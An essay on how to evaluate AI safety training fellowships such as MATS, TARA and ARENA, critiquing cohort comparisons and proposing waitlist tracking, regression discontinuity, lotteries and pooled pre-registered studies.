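Fellows who leave are a poor comparison group for those who continue. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 75% of fellows continue. If MATS accepts 80% of those who apply to continue, then about 94% of fellows must apply, and MATS rejected roughly three in four of those who leave. Some of the others may leave for good jobs where they don't publish, which would widen the publication gap between the two groups even if they didn't need more time.

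Selection would not have to be very accurate to produce the whole difference. In the sixth cohort, 57 of 75 fellows published. Suppose the same 57 would have published without the extension. If MATS had picked the 33 extension fellows at random, about 25 of them would have published. In fact 31 did, so mentors and MATS would only have had to pick about six more future authors than random selection would have. In the seventh cohort, they would have had to pick about two more. Mentors who had watched these projects for ten weeks could plausibly have done that.

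To separate the two causes, MATS would need to record how far along each project was when the main phase ended, including whether it had a draft and how likely the mentor thought it was to be published. It could then compare fellows who stayed for the extension with fellows who left but had similar prospects, counting both groups' publications the same length of time after the main phase. If the gap in publications disappeared, selection would be the likely explanation. If it remained, the extension might be helping, or the people deciding who stayed might have known something that the records left out.

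Random assignment would remove that doubt. MATS could accept its strongest extension applicants as usual and draw lots among those it was unsure about. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the publication rate from 60% to 80%, it would need about 80 people in each group. If each cohort had 40 borderline applicants for 20 remaining places, reaching that number would take four cohorts, or a little over a year at MATS's current pace, plus time for the fellows to publish. The result would apply to borderline fellows, the people affected when MATS decides how many extension places to fund.

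MATS could run a different experiment without turning anyone away, by randomly offering extensions of either 6 or 12 months to accepted fellows who would be happy with either. This would show what the second six months add, but not whether an extension is better than none.

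## Can one cohort or program be compared with another?

Organizers rarely run experiments like these. They usually judge a change by comparing the cohort that had it with an earlier one. MATS, for example, recently made a large change to how it selects fellows. According to the May 2026 analysis of MATS data, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants in cohorts 7.0 and 8.0. In 9.0, MATS added some central review, and in 10.0 it reviewed all applications centrally before the streams ranked applicants. The analysis uses the mentor composite, among other measures, to assess whether the quality of fellows improved.

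| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Middle half of ratings | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0, summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 22% |
| 7.0, winter 2024-25 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 33% |
| 8.0, summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 25% |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 40% |

According to the analysis, there was no clear jump in quality, and around 25-35% of fellows scored 8 or above. That range leaves out the 40% for cohort 9.0, which is the best evidence in the table that central review helped. It also leaves out the 22% for cohort 6.0, but that figure must be wrong if the quartiles are right, because they show that a quarter of those fellows scored about 8.12 or higher.

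### Is the rise bigger than chance would produce?

The mean rose by 0.36 points between cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. A simple test divides this by the standard error, which is the typical difference that chance would produce between two cohorts of equal quality:

standard error = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of fellows and s is the standard deviation of their ratings. The analysis doesn't report s, but if ratings follow a bell curve, the middle half of them spans about 1.35 standard deviations. Dividing that span by 1.35 gives an s between 0.9 and 1.3 for the four cohorts, with an average of 1.1.

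standard error = 1.1 × √(1/106 + 1/93) = 0.156

0.36 / 0.156 = 2.3

Chance alone would produce a difference of 2.3 standard errors or more about one time in 50. The share of fellows at 8 or above rose from 25% to 40%, which is also a difference of about 2.3 standard errors, but it comes from the same ratings and so isn't separate evidence.

The analysis therefore wasn't justified in describing the ratings as stable, but the evidence for a jump isn't strong either. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from 0.05 to 0.67 points. Cohort 9.0 was only 0.18 points ahead of 7.0, or about one standard error. The table also shows three cohort-to-cohort changes, and the chance that at least one would be this large by luck is about 6%.

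### Did central review cause it?

Even a clearly real rise could have another cause. It is also uncertain when central review began. In the comparison, 8.0 counts as fully decentralized, but according to another part of the MATS analysis, 8.0 and 9.0 both had central review scores. If MATS used those scores to select the 8.0 fellows, the right comparison is 6.0 and 7.0 together against 8.0 and 9.0 together. The means are then 7.26 and 7.33, a difference well within what chance could produce.

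The mentors also changed, and some rate more generously than others. In winter 2023-24, for example, 16 of the 23 mentors were new. A new group of mentors could raise the average rating even if the fellows were no better. Ratings could also stay level while fellows improve, if mentors judge fellows against others they have recently worked with.

The simple test also assumes that every rating is independent, but a generous mentor raises the ratings of all their fellows. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

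effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of fellows per mentor and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the mentor. Suppose ρ is a third, as research on staff appraisals suggests it might be. With two fellows per mentor, the 106 and 93 ratings carry as much information as about 80 and 70 independent ones, and the rise is 2.0 standard errors instead of 2.3. With four fellows per mentor, it is 1.6.

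MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for cohort 8.0, or 1.7 fellows per mentor. An average like this can hide large groups. In winter 2023-24, for example, one mentor had ten scholars. The page also doesn't explain why the analysis has ratings for 106 fellows, more than the 98 listed. If some of them are duplicates, the sample is smaller than 106.

The comparison also depends on how the ratings were combined into one score. MATS had calculated its own composites for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, and another part of the MATS analysis gives their means as 6.98 to 7.10. Cohort 9.0 had no such composite, so the analysis averaged the four ratings. The comparison of cohorts appears to use this plain average throughout, which is the right approach, and it gives 7.34 for cohort 7.0. The choice of formula therefore changed that cohort's mean by at least 0.24 points, which is most of the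 rise that central review is supposed to explain. Mixing the two formulas would produce a larger jump than the table shows. A plain average also can't correct for differences in the evaluation forms, and the analysis warns that its measures changed between cohorts.

MATS's other measures can't be used to compare cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. The average score for research plans fell from 79.8 to 2.8, but only because MATS changed its scoring scheme. Fellows in 9.0 have also had much less time to publish than those in 8.0.

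### A changing pool of applicants

The applicant pool limits how strong a cohort can be. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, also part of the May 2026 analysis, reports the number of completed applications and applicants' level of education.

| Cohort | Applications | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| 7.0 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% |
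| 8.0 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 35% | 32% | 8% |

From 6.0 to 9.0, the table shows a falling share of applicants at bachelor's level and a rising share at doctoral level. According to the written summary, applicants are gradually becoming less formally qualified, with the bachelor's share growing and the doctoral share shrinking modestly. The doctoral share does drop sharply in 10.0, but that cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, while those for the other cohorts add up to roughly 100% once the few applicants without college are included. Many doctoral applicants are probably missing from the 10.0 figures. If all the missing applicants were doctoral, the doctoral share would be 33% and the upward trend would have continued.

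Applicants' education hardly changed between MATS 8.0 and 9.0, so it is unlikely to explain the rise in ratings. Applicants may have differed in other ways, such as how much safety research they had already done. MATS could adjust for these differences only if it had measured them the same way in both cohorts.

The analysis concludes that the applicant pool probably limits the quality of fellows more than the selection process does. The ratings can't show this, because they would also stay level if central review chose better people from a weaker pool, or if mentors became stricter as fellows improved. The analysis also suggests that keeping ratings level while cohorts grew is an achievement, but the analysis has ratings for fewer fellows in 9.0 than in 8.0.

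### How many fellows would a fair comparison need?

Suppose none of these problems existed and two cohorts differed only in how MATS selected them. The number of fellows needed in each would be roughly:

n = 16 × s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 is rounded and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, while limiting false alarms to 5%. To detect a change of 0.3 points when the standard deviation is 1, MATS would need 16 / 0.09, or about 180 fellows in each group. The table also shows the result for a standard deviation of 1.1, with two fellows per mentor and a third of the variation coming from mentors.

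| Real difference | Fellows per group, simplest case | Fellows per group, with MATS-like ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | 103 |
| 0.3 points | 178 | 287 |
| 0.2 points | 400 | 645 |
| 0.1 points | 1,600 | 2,581 |

Halving the difference a program wants to detect quadruples the number of fellows it needs. With 100 fellows in each cohort and independent ratings, MATS would detect a real improvement of 0.3 points only about half the time. A result of "no clear jump" is therefore weak evidence that a change did nothing. Small samples also exaggerate the improvements they detect. With 100 fellows per cohort, a difference must reach about 0.31 points to be statistically significant, so a true improvement of 0.2 points would reach significance only if the measured difference overstated it by at least 50%.

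Organizers could combine several cohorts to get enough people for a comparison, but only if they kept the rest of the program the same across those cohorts. Few would want to do that, because they usually change a program to fix a problem.

### Several changes at once

Between its summer 2023 and winter 2023-24 cohorts, MATS cut the stipend, introduced a coding test for some applicants and replaced Scholar Support with Research Management. It also moved to a new office, lengthened the research phase from eight weeks to ten, replaced an introductory course with its own curriculum and reduced the number of guest seminars from 23 to 12. Scholars' average likelihood of recommending the program rose from 8.9 to 9.2, and the Net Promoter Score rose from +69 to +74.

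The rise of 0.3 points is the sum of at least nine things: the effects of those seven changes, the effect of having different people, and chance. The total doesn't show how much each contributed. The new office might have added 0.5 points while the lower stipend took away 0.2, or the seminars might account for the whole rise. Surveying more scholars wouldn't separate the effects of the seven changes, because they were all made at the same time.

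To separate the effects of seven features, MATS would have to run cohorts with different combinations of them. Even if the effects simply added up, estimating all seven and a baseline would take at least eight cohorts, or more than two and a half years at three cohorts a year. Varying one feature within a cohort, where everyone shares the same office and season, would be quicker.

MATS still changes several things at once. Its *Summer 2026* page describes cohort 10.0 as its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or about 1.2 fellows per mentor, down from 1.7 the previous summer. The program was also two weeks longer than the previous summer's, and it was the first to use fully central review. If mentors rate these fellows more highly, it may be because the mentors had more time for each one. For autumn, MATS went back to ten weeks and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who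 want to found organizations, so that cohort won't isolate the effect of central review either.

### What if a few fellows matter most?

All of these comparisons use averages, which may miss what matters. A commenter on the summer 2023 retrospective suspected that the best one to five scholars and the best one to three pieces of research would each account for most of the cohort's impact. As a potential donor, the commenter cared more about whether the research was good than about average survey ratings. MATS replied that the estimate for scholars was plausible, but that it couldn't properly judge research and careers until 3 to 12 months after the program.

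If the commenter is right, luck makes cohorts very hard to compare. Suppose each of 60 fellows has a 5% chance of producing 100 units of impact and otherwise produces one. The average cohort would have three exceptional fellows, but about one cohort in five would have none or one, and about as many would have five or more. A cohort with one exceptional fellow would produce 159 units and a cohort with five would produce 555, even though the organizers selected and trained both equally well.

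Suppose a better selection process raised a fellow's chance of being exceptional from 5% to 7.5%. Expected impact would rise by more than 40%, but organizers would need nearly 1,500 fellows under each process to detect the change reliably. MATS had only 446 fellows in its first four years.

Mentor ratings vary less, but a cohort's mean rating barely reflects exceptional people. Replacing an average fellow in cohort 9.0 with one who got a 10 on everything would raise the mean by less than 0.03 points. A program could even raise both its mean and its share of fellows rated 8 or above while reducing its total impact, if it replaced a few brilliant but unreliable applicants with solid ones who all earn an 8.

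Organizers could instead look at the strongest work from each cohort. The same commenter thought that producing original research during MATS was a good sign of future potential, but noted that a scholar might do well because a mentor provided a ready-made project. MATS added that some mentors care less about output and encourage scholars to change direction often to develop their judgment. The best papers from two cohorts may therefore reflect the mentors as much as the scholars. Nobody has measured how concentrated MATS's impact is, so organizers can't yet tell how misleading the averages are.

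### Acceptance rates

Programs differ even more than cohorts do, starting with how selective they are. The first AI Safety Camp, a ten-day research retreat in 2018, accepted 78% of its 32 applicants, while MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023-24.

A gap this large in acceptance rates could explain a difference in careers even if neither program had any effect. Suppose that 20% of each program's applicants would enter AI safety with or without a fellowship, and that both programs identify these people perfectly. A program that accepts 15% of applicants could fill every place with them and report a placement rate of 100%. A program that accepts 78% would also take all of them, but its placement rate would be only 26%.

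Acceptance rates are still not a direct measure of quality. The rate is the number of places divided by the number of applicants, and either can change without any change in standards. The camp's organizers originally booked an apartment for 12 people, but they considered most of the applications strong, so they rented a whole hostel. If they had kept the apartment, they could have accepted at most 38% of the same applicants.

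Acceptance rates also depend on the application process. MATS deliberately sets demanding questions and accepts that they discourage some promising people, so part of its selection happens before anyone applies. An easier form would attract more applicants and make the program look more selective. Rates also vary within a program. Rocket and colleagues report rates from 2.6% to 33% for individual MATS mentors in winter 2023-24, and the previous summer one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met their standards.

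### A part-time course and a full-time one

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches ARENA's curriculum to people who can't leave their jobs, studies or families for weeks. Its first cohort met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025, with a teaching assistant joining remotely. The organizers' paper, *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, reports a cost of 899 Australian dollars per participant. The table compares that cohort with ARENA's summer 2026 course.

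| | TARA, 2025 | ARENA 8.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 21 of 46 applicants (46%) | 35 of 571 applicants (6%) |
| Finished | 19 of 21 who started | 26 of 27 who started |
| Time | 14 Saturdays and about 3.4 hours of study in most weeks | Five weeks, the first optional |
| Reinforcement learning | Left out | One week |
| Housing | Participants live at home | ARENA provides it |

These courses differ in participants, content and year as well as format, and ARENA had expanded its curriculum by 2026. If ARENA's graduates did better, the full-time format would be only one possible reason.

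TARA's cost needs adjusting as well. Its organizers added after publishing their report that they had volunteered or been paid from other grants, and that the cost would otherwise have been much higher. They also had free venues. If two organizers had each worked ten hours a week for 20 weeks at 50 Australian dollars an hour, paying them would have roughly doubled the cost, to about 1,850 dollars per participant. The cost per participant also depends on the size of the group. Most of the spending was fixed, and an additional participant would have cost only 382 dollars, so with a group of ten, each participant would have cost about 1,470 dollars.

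Volunteer labor also made the first AI Safety Camp look cheap. It cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of the 21 accepted applicants who could come. Most of the organizers were exhausted afterwards and weren't going to run another camp any time soon, so a funder would have needed new volunteers to repeat it at that price.

Adjusting for participants' own time works in the other direction. An engineer who takes five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA loses salary that isn't counted in any budget. TARA's participants could keep working, though they gave up their Saturdays.

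Career results are also hard to compare. In mid-2026, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* advertised that 60% of surveyed 2025 TARA graduates had obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. That was nine of the 15 graduates TARA had tracked. Because the outcomes of the other four are unknown, the share of all 19 could be anywhere from 47% to 68%. TARA's 60% can't be compared with MATS's claim that 80% of its alumni work in the field, because TARA counts a place on a fellowship such as MATS as a success. Holton and Yagudin similarly wrote that AI Safety Camp's costs are hard to compare with those of programs that help people at different stages of their careers.

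Later TARA cohorts may not match the first. One commenter on the report said that a course's first run usually attracts the most pent-up demand, but expected returns to diminish less for TARA because people are unlikely to come from abroad for a part-time course. Other cities should therefore have keen applicants of their own. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reported about 75 participants across six cities for the first round of 2026, with nine places still open after the original deadline. Repeated runs in the same city would still have to recruit less keen applicants, and a larger program needs more good teachers.

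Many of TARA's participants couldn't have attended ARENA's five weeks in London, so comparing TARA with studying alone better reflects the choice they faced. On average, participants estimated that they had a 42% chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone. If that is right, about eight of the 19 would have finished it without TARA, and the course added 11 completions at about 1,700 Australian dollars each, excluding the organizers' pay. Participants may have underestimated their chances, though, because they had just completed the course together.

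A funder still has to choose between the formats. A TARA organizer estimated that its part-time model would cost 5 to 15 times less than in-person fellowships even if it relied less heavily on volunteers. If TARA raised each participant's chance of a safety career by 5 percentage points, a course costing ten times as much would have to raise it by 50 points to add as many people per dollar. TARA's report says the part-time model keeps at least 70% of the quality of existing programs, but gives no measurement to support this. If most of the impact comes from a few exceptional graduates, the funder also needs to know which format produces more of them, and 19 graduates are far too few to tell.

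## What comparison groups could a fellowship build?

A fellowship could compare its fellows with applicants who nearly got in, instead of with another program or its own past. Thomas-Walters points out that all 17 programs in the 2026 audit could do this, because they turn away most of their applicants, score them and keep their contact details. None had published such a comparison or randomized anything, though an audit of public documents can miss internal work. One program, ML4Good, responded that it would aim to follow up a comparison group for its next cohort. The closest study Thomas-Walters found came from effective altruism, where Fodor and Tidmarsh surveyed conference attendees in 2024 and compared how they and a control group changed over time.

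### Following the waitlist

The easiest method is to save the list of everyone who reached the last stage of selection, then look them all up on a fixed date, admitted or not. Waitlisted applicants are a better comparison group than rejected applicants as a whole, because mentors wanted to work with them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the May 2026 analysis, reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 cohort. Mentors ranked 189 of those applicants, and MATS offered places to 126 and waitlisted the other 63.

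Suppose that a year later 80% of the people with offers work in AI safety, and 60% of the waitlisted people do. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 126 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 63) = 0.071

The 95% interval for the 20-point gap would run from about 6 to 34 points. A study this size would detect a difference between true rates of 80% and 60% about four times in five, but a difference between 80% and 70% only about three times in ten.

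Detecting a gap is easier than explaining it. The applicants whom mentors ranked highest got the offers, and those ranked lower went on the waitlist, so the first group may have been more likely to enter the field from the start. The observed gap is the program's effect plus this head start:

| Share of people with offers who would have entered the field without MATS | Head start over the waitlist | Effect of MATS |
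|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| 70% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 80% | 20 points | 0 points |
| 85% | 25 points | −5 points |

All four rows would give MATS the same data. Tracking more people would measure the 20-point difference more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much of it the program caused. The comparison measures the program's effect only if the ranking was unrelated to who would have entered the field anyway, and mentors rank people because they think the two are related.

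Waitlisted applicants can also join another fellowship. Of the 647 alumni in Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, 139 had done more than one, and people who just missed a place have more reason than most to look for another. Suppose waitlisted applicants would each have a 50% chance of entering the field without a fellowship, but a third of them join another program that raises their chance to 80%. The waitlist then averages 60%. Even if MATS fellows had no head start and entered the field at a rate of 80%, the 20-point gap between the groups would understate the 30 points a fellowship adds for someone who would otherwise have none. The gap would still measure what a place at MATS adds for people who have those alternatives.

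MATS should record these other fellowships but keep the people who joined them in the comparison. They are probably the more able and determined members of the waitlist, so dropping them would make MATS look better than it is. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post updated in September 2026, urges organizations to send rejection letters that redirect people and help them improve their skills. If the letters work, they will also shrink the gap between fellows and rejected applicants.

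If the check came a year after selection, many fellows would still be in the MATS extension. If they counted as "in the field", part of the gap between fellows and the comparison group would exist by definition. Thomas-Walters suggests checking 18 months after the admission decision, but a 12-month extension would only just have ended by then, so 24 months would be safer.

### Matching people who look alike

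An evaluator can try to remove the head start by pairing each participant with a similar person who didn't take part. *Science Identity and Career Intentions*, by Jewell, Naumann and colleagues, did this in 2022 for 15 biology students at Nevada State University who had received scholarships, faculty mentoring and career workshops for two to four years. The researchers surveyed 106 other biology students and matched the participants with 15 who had similar grades, credits and research experience.

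The program's students sought out mentors more often than the comparison students did. They were no more likely to feel that they belonged in science or to see themselves as scientists, but more of them wanted to work in science or go to graduate school. The comparison students leaned toward professional degrees such as medicine.

With 15 pairs, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, so finding no difference in belonging is weak evidence that there was none. The program offered its students early access to research, but the researchers compared them with students who had also done research. If doing research is one of the ways the program makes people feel like scientists, the matching removed that part of the program's effect from the comparison. Jewell and colleagues acknowledge that research experience in both groups may have hidden the benefit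 of mentoring.

A fellowship should therefore match people only on what it knew before the program began. Even then, matching works only if the records contain everything that influenced both admission and later success. At MATS, reviewers' scores explain about 12% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so a mentor could easily notice something in an interview that no record contains.

### Comparing people on either side of a line

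If a program admits everyone who scores above 70, applicants with 71 and 69 are probably much alike, but only one of them gets in. A regression discontinuity design uses this. The evaluator fits a line through the outcomes of people near the cutoff and looks for a jump:

outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + effect × admitted

Here b allows for higher scorers doing better anyway, and "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for the rest. If the program makes some exceptions, the evaluator divides by the change in the share admitted:

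effect = jump in outcome / jump in share admitted

For example, if crossing the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of a place from 10% to 70% and raises the share who later work in the field by 9 percentage points, the estimated effect of a place is 9 / 0.6 = 15 percentage points.

The design assumes that nothing except admission changes suddenly at the cutoff. This assumption fails if reviewers raise a favored applicant's score, or if organizers choose the cutoff after seeing whom it would exclude.

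Thomas-Walters argues that the order of applicants within a few points of the threshold is close to a coin toss, citing a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.37. If the changes follow a bell curve, two people who start half a point apart would swap places about 40% of the time, compared with about 15% for two people who start two points apart. The argument therefore holds for a narrow band around the cutoff, which contains few people.

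Research funders have far more applicants than fellowships do, and several studies have used their funding cutoffs. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared early-career scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with those who narrowly won one. The near misses received $0.29 million less each from the NIH over the next five years, but the difference disappeared in the five years after that. Among scientists who stayed active and had scored within five points of the threshold, a near miss raised the chance of publishing a highly cited paper in the next ten years by 6.1%.

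This finding is a reason not to assume that rejected applicants do worse, but it covers only people who stayed active. If rejection drove out the weaker scientists, the remaining near misses would look better even if rejection had improved nobody's work. A fellowship should count everyone who was near its cutoff, including people who left the field.

An earlier study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships also used the funding line and found that winners published 20% more over the next five years. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, doubt that the method suits these fellowships. They found that 12.3% of applicants from 1996 to 2008 received funding decisions that didn't match their scores, because staff also weighed the institute's priorities and the quality of the training. The method can handle a few exceptions, but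 they argue that this much discretion leaves no real cutoff.

They matched winners with similar unsuccessful applicants instead. In their sample of about 14,000 people, 26.6% of winners and 16.5% of unsuccessful applicants later received an NIH research grant, a gap of 10.1 points. After matching, the gap was between 4.0 and 6.3 points. Differences between the applicants therefore seem to account for roughly 40% to 60% of the original gap, even in a group whose scores were all fairly good. The headline range excludes an estimate of 1.5 points from a version that matched closely on institute, year and score. That estimate is not clearly different from zero.

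In summer 2026, MATS set a cutoff by sending roughly the top 600 applicants by application score to mentors. But according to MATS, mentors hardly ever ranked the lowest-scoring applicants they saw. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore had almost no more chance of a place than those just below it, so an evaluator can't estimate the fellowship's effect by comparing the two groups. MATS also made exceptions to the cutoff, advancing 118 applicants on recommendations for particular streams.

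The useful cutoff comes later in the selection process, between the last person each stream accepted and the first person it put on the waitlist. But the people who set this cutoff know the applicants. If a mentor takes two fellows because the third applicant seemed much weaker, the second and third are not nearly equal. MATS could reduce this problem by fixing each stream's number of places before mentors see any applications.

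That would still leave few people. With 40 applicants on each side of the cutoff, a comparison would detect a difference between rates of 80% and 60% only about half the time. Adjusting for scores, as the formula above does, makes the difference even harder to detect, because the people with higher scores are also the ones who got in, so the effect of admission is hard to separate from the effect of the score. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle, the evaluator needs about 2.75 times as many people as in a randomized trial, or about 440 instead of 160 for rates of 80% and 60%.

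### Drawing lots among near-equals

A lottery removes the head start that accepted applicants would otherwise have over rejected ones. Mentors accept the applicants they clearly want and reject those they don't, and the program draws lots among those they can't choose between. Winners and losers of the draw are alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. The draw has to be honest, and the evaluator has to analyze everyone in the group the draw assigned them to.

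Some research funders already use lotteries to choose among similarly rated applicants. From its February 2019 call, the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) planned to draw lots among postdoctoral fellowship applications that its reviewers considered equally good and worth funding. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to decide which applications enter the draw. A statistical model estimates each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is, and proposals whose range of plausible ranks includes the funding line go into the lottery. Reviewers agree least about proposals near that line. After a trial, the SNSF extended lotteries to all its schemes, according to Research Professional News.

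These funders draw lots to settle ties, but the applicants who lose also make an ideal comparison group if there are enough of them. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation once had 33 good fellowship applications left that its committees could not choose between, and it picked 17 at random, Research Professional News reported. With 17 winners and 16 losers, an evaluator could reliably detect only a gap of about 50 percentage points or more between the groups.

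The best example from research training is CeMENT, a two-day mentoring workshop for female assistant professors of economics, which the American Economic Association's committee on women started in 2004. More people applied than it could take, so the organizers grouped applicants by research area and drew lots within each group. In *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020) followed 202 women who won a place and 163 who didn't, from six cohorts over ten years.

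The workshop raised the chance of having a tenured or tenure-track job by 11 percentage points, from a base of about 70%, though the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 22. It had no significant effect on having tenure somewhere. The researchers used public records, university websites and LinkedIn to find all but seven people 4 to 14 years after the workshop, and AI safety researchers should be no harder to look up.

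Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Moving those 28 into the workshop group would have spoiled the comparison, because people who try again are more determined than people who don't. Ginther and colleagues compared the women by their original draw and then corrected for the losers who got in later:

effect of attending = gap between the groups as drawn / difference in the share who attended

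If everyone who won a place attended, the attendance rates were 100% for winners and 17% for losers, so an 11-point effect of attending corresponds to a gap of about nine points between the two groups. MATS would need the same correction, because it runs three cohorts a year and someone who loses a draw in spring can apply again within months.

### Randomizing a feature

The designs above all estimate how much people benefit from a place in the program. To find out whether fellows need a weekly meeting with a research manager, MATS would have to admit fellows as usual, so nobody would lose a place, and then randomly assign some to weekly meetings and others to fortnightly ones.

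Pfund and colleagues (2014) tested a feature on this scale in *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*. They recruited 283 mentors, each with one mentee, at 16 universities and medical centers, and randomly assigned 144 of the mentors to an eight-hour course on mentoring. Mentors rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 26 skills before the course and three months after it.

| | Trained mentors | Untrained mentors |
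|---|---|---|
| Rise in mentors' ratings of themselves | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same, when mentors re-rated their starting skill afterwards | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Rise in mentees' ratings, when they re-rated the starting skill afterwards | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Mentees who noticed at least two improvements | 44% | 24% |

Mentors who took the course gained 0.40, but mentors who didn't take it gained nearly half as much. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the course with the whole gain. The mentees' opinions are more informative than the mentors', because 93% of mentees didn't know whether their mentor had taken the course. The two groups of mentees did not differ significantly in the ordinary before-and-after comparison. They differed only when mentees looked back, and the abstract gives only that result. The trial is decent evidence that the course changed mentors' behavior a little,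 but it did not measure whether mentees published more or stayed in research.

For its own trial, MATS could pair fellows in the same stream and toss a coin to assign one from each pair to each group. Comparing fellows who share a mentor would keep differences in how strictly mentors rate from affecting the results. With 60 fellows in each group, the smallest difference MATS could reliably detect would be 0.57 points in the mentor composite, which is large. Running three cohorts the same way would lower that to 0.33 points within about a year.

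MATS could speed this up by changing the meetings halfway through the program, after mentors have given a first rating. If the first and final ratings have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first rating multiplies the number of fellows needed by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.7, MATS would need about half as many fellows.

The outcome has to be something that meetings could change within weeks. According to the National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019), attitudes respond to mentoring faster than behavior or careers do. But fellows with weekly meetings may rate the program higher just because they got more attention, so a better outcome would be the quality of their finished work, graded by someone who doesn't know how often they met.

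Spillover between fellows is harder to avoid. They share an office, and someone with weekly meetings will pass on advice to a friend who has fewer. If the friend gets 30% of the benefit, a true effect of 0.5 points will look like 0.35. Spillover can also exaggerate an effect if weekly meetings leave research managers too busy to answer the other fellows' questions.

One remedy is to assign whole streams instead of individuals, since fellows in the same stream talk to each other most. But with three fellows per stream, and a third of the variation in ratings coming from mentors, MATS would need about 67% more fellows to get the same precision. Assigning whole offices would be worse, because with only two offices, Berkeley and London, the trial would in effect have two participants. For meetings, I expect most advice to concern one person's project, so assigning individuals and asking them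 afterwards how much of it they shared seems the better compromise.

### Would mentors and applicants accept this?

In the comments on the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to allocating places by lottery. He argued that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants. He also thinks powerful AI may be only a few years away, so a slightly worse cohort could do lasting harm. He expects the results of a lottery to take 6 to 18 months.

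Thomas-Walters replied that a study of past applicants would require no lottery and would not give any mentor a fellow they hadn't chosen. It would also avoid most of the wait, since applicants from 2024 have had two years to find work. This answers Kidd's objections, but such a study would provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than a lottery would.

A lottery confined to close calls would also do less harm than Kidd fears. Suppose MATS fills 20 of its 126 places by lottery from 40 borderline applicants, and the 20 whom mentors would have picked would have earned ratings half a point higher on average than the other 20. The lottery would then be expected to lower the average rating by a quarter of a point for those 20 places and by 0.04 points for the whole cohort. Mentors who dislike the idea could opt out. MATS would learn nothing about its strongest applicants, who may account for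 most of its impact, because they would not be in the lottery. It would learn whether adding places is worthwhile, which a funder deciding between 100 and 120 fellows needs to know.

Applicants may feel that losing a draw is unfair, especially at an important point in their careers. But when mentors can't tell two people apart, choosing by instinct also depends partly on luck and leaves more room for favoritism. A commenter suggested announcing the lottery in advance and giving losers a certificate saying they had qualified. The SNSF (2019) promised to tell applicants if a draw had excluded them. The Humboldt Foundation did not tell its applicants about the draw, which is harder to defend.

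Applicants gave their details to get a place, so tracking them raises a question of consent. Thomas-Walters recommends asking for permission on the application form. For past applicants, a program would need fresh consent or a documented legal justification, and should remove names before the analysis.

Looking up all 189 ranked applicants would take a modest amount of staff time, about 95 hours if two people each spend 15 minutes on every applicant. Another commenter proposed paying rejected applicants $50 to complete a survey, which would cost at most $3,150 for the whole waitlist.

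### Pooling programs and registering the outcome

Most fellowships are too small to run any of these admission comparisons on their own. Thomas-Walters lists ARENA at 30 participants and LASR Labs, a research program in London, at 12 to 16, and proposes combining data from several programs. If five programs each contributed 16 lottery winners and 16 losers, each group would have 80 people after one round.

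They would have to compare lottery winners with lottery losers within each program before averaging the results. The invented figures below describe lotteries at two programs that have no effect on anyone.

| | Winners | Losers | Enter the field either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 30 | 10 | 80% |
| Program B | 10 | 30 | 40% |

Overall, 28 of the 40 winners (70%) and 20 of the 40 losers (50%) enter the field. Within each program, winners and losers enter at the same rate. The 20-point gap appears only because most winners come from the program with the stronger applicants.

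Pooling also requires the programs to agree on what outcome to measure, but some count a place on another fellowship as success and others don't. The pooled result would be an average, so it could hide the difference between an excellent program and a useless one.

A commenter on the audit worried that MATS could run the study privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Programs can prevent this by registering a date-stamped plan on a public website before anyone looks at the data. The plan should name the applicants they will follow, the main outcome, the date they will check it and the calculation they will use. Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in should then decide which jobs count.

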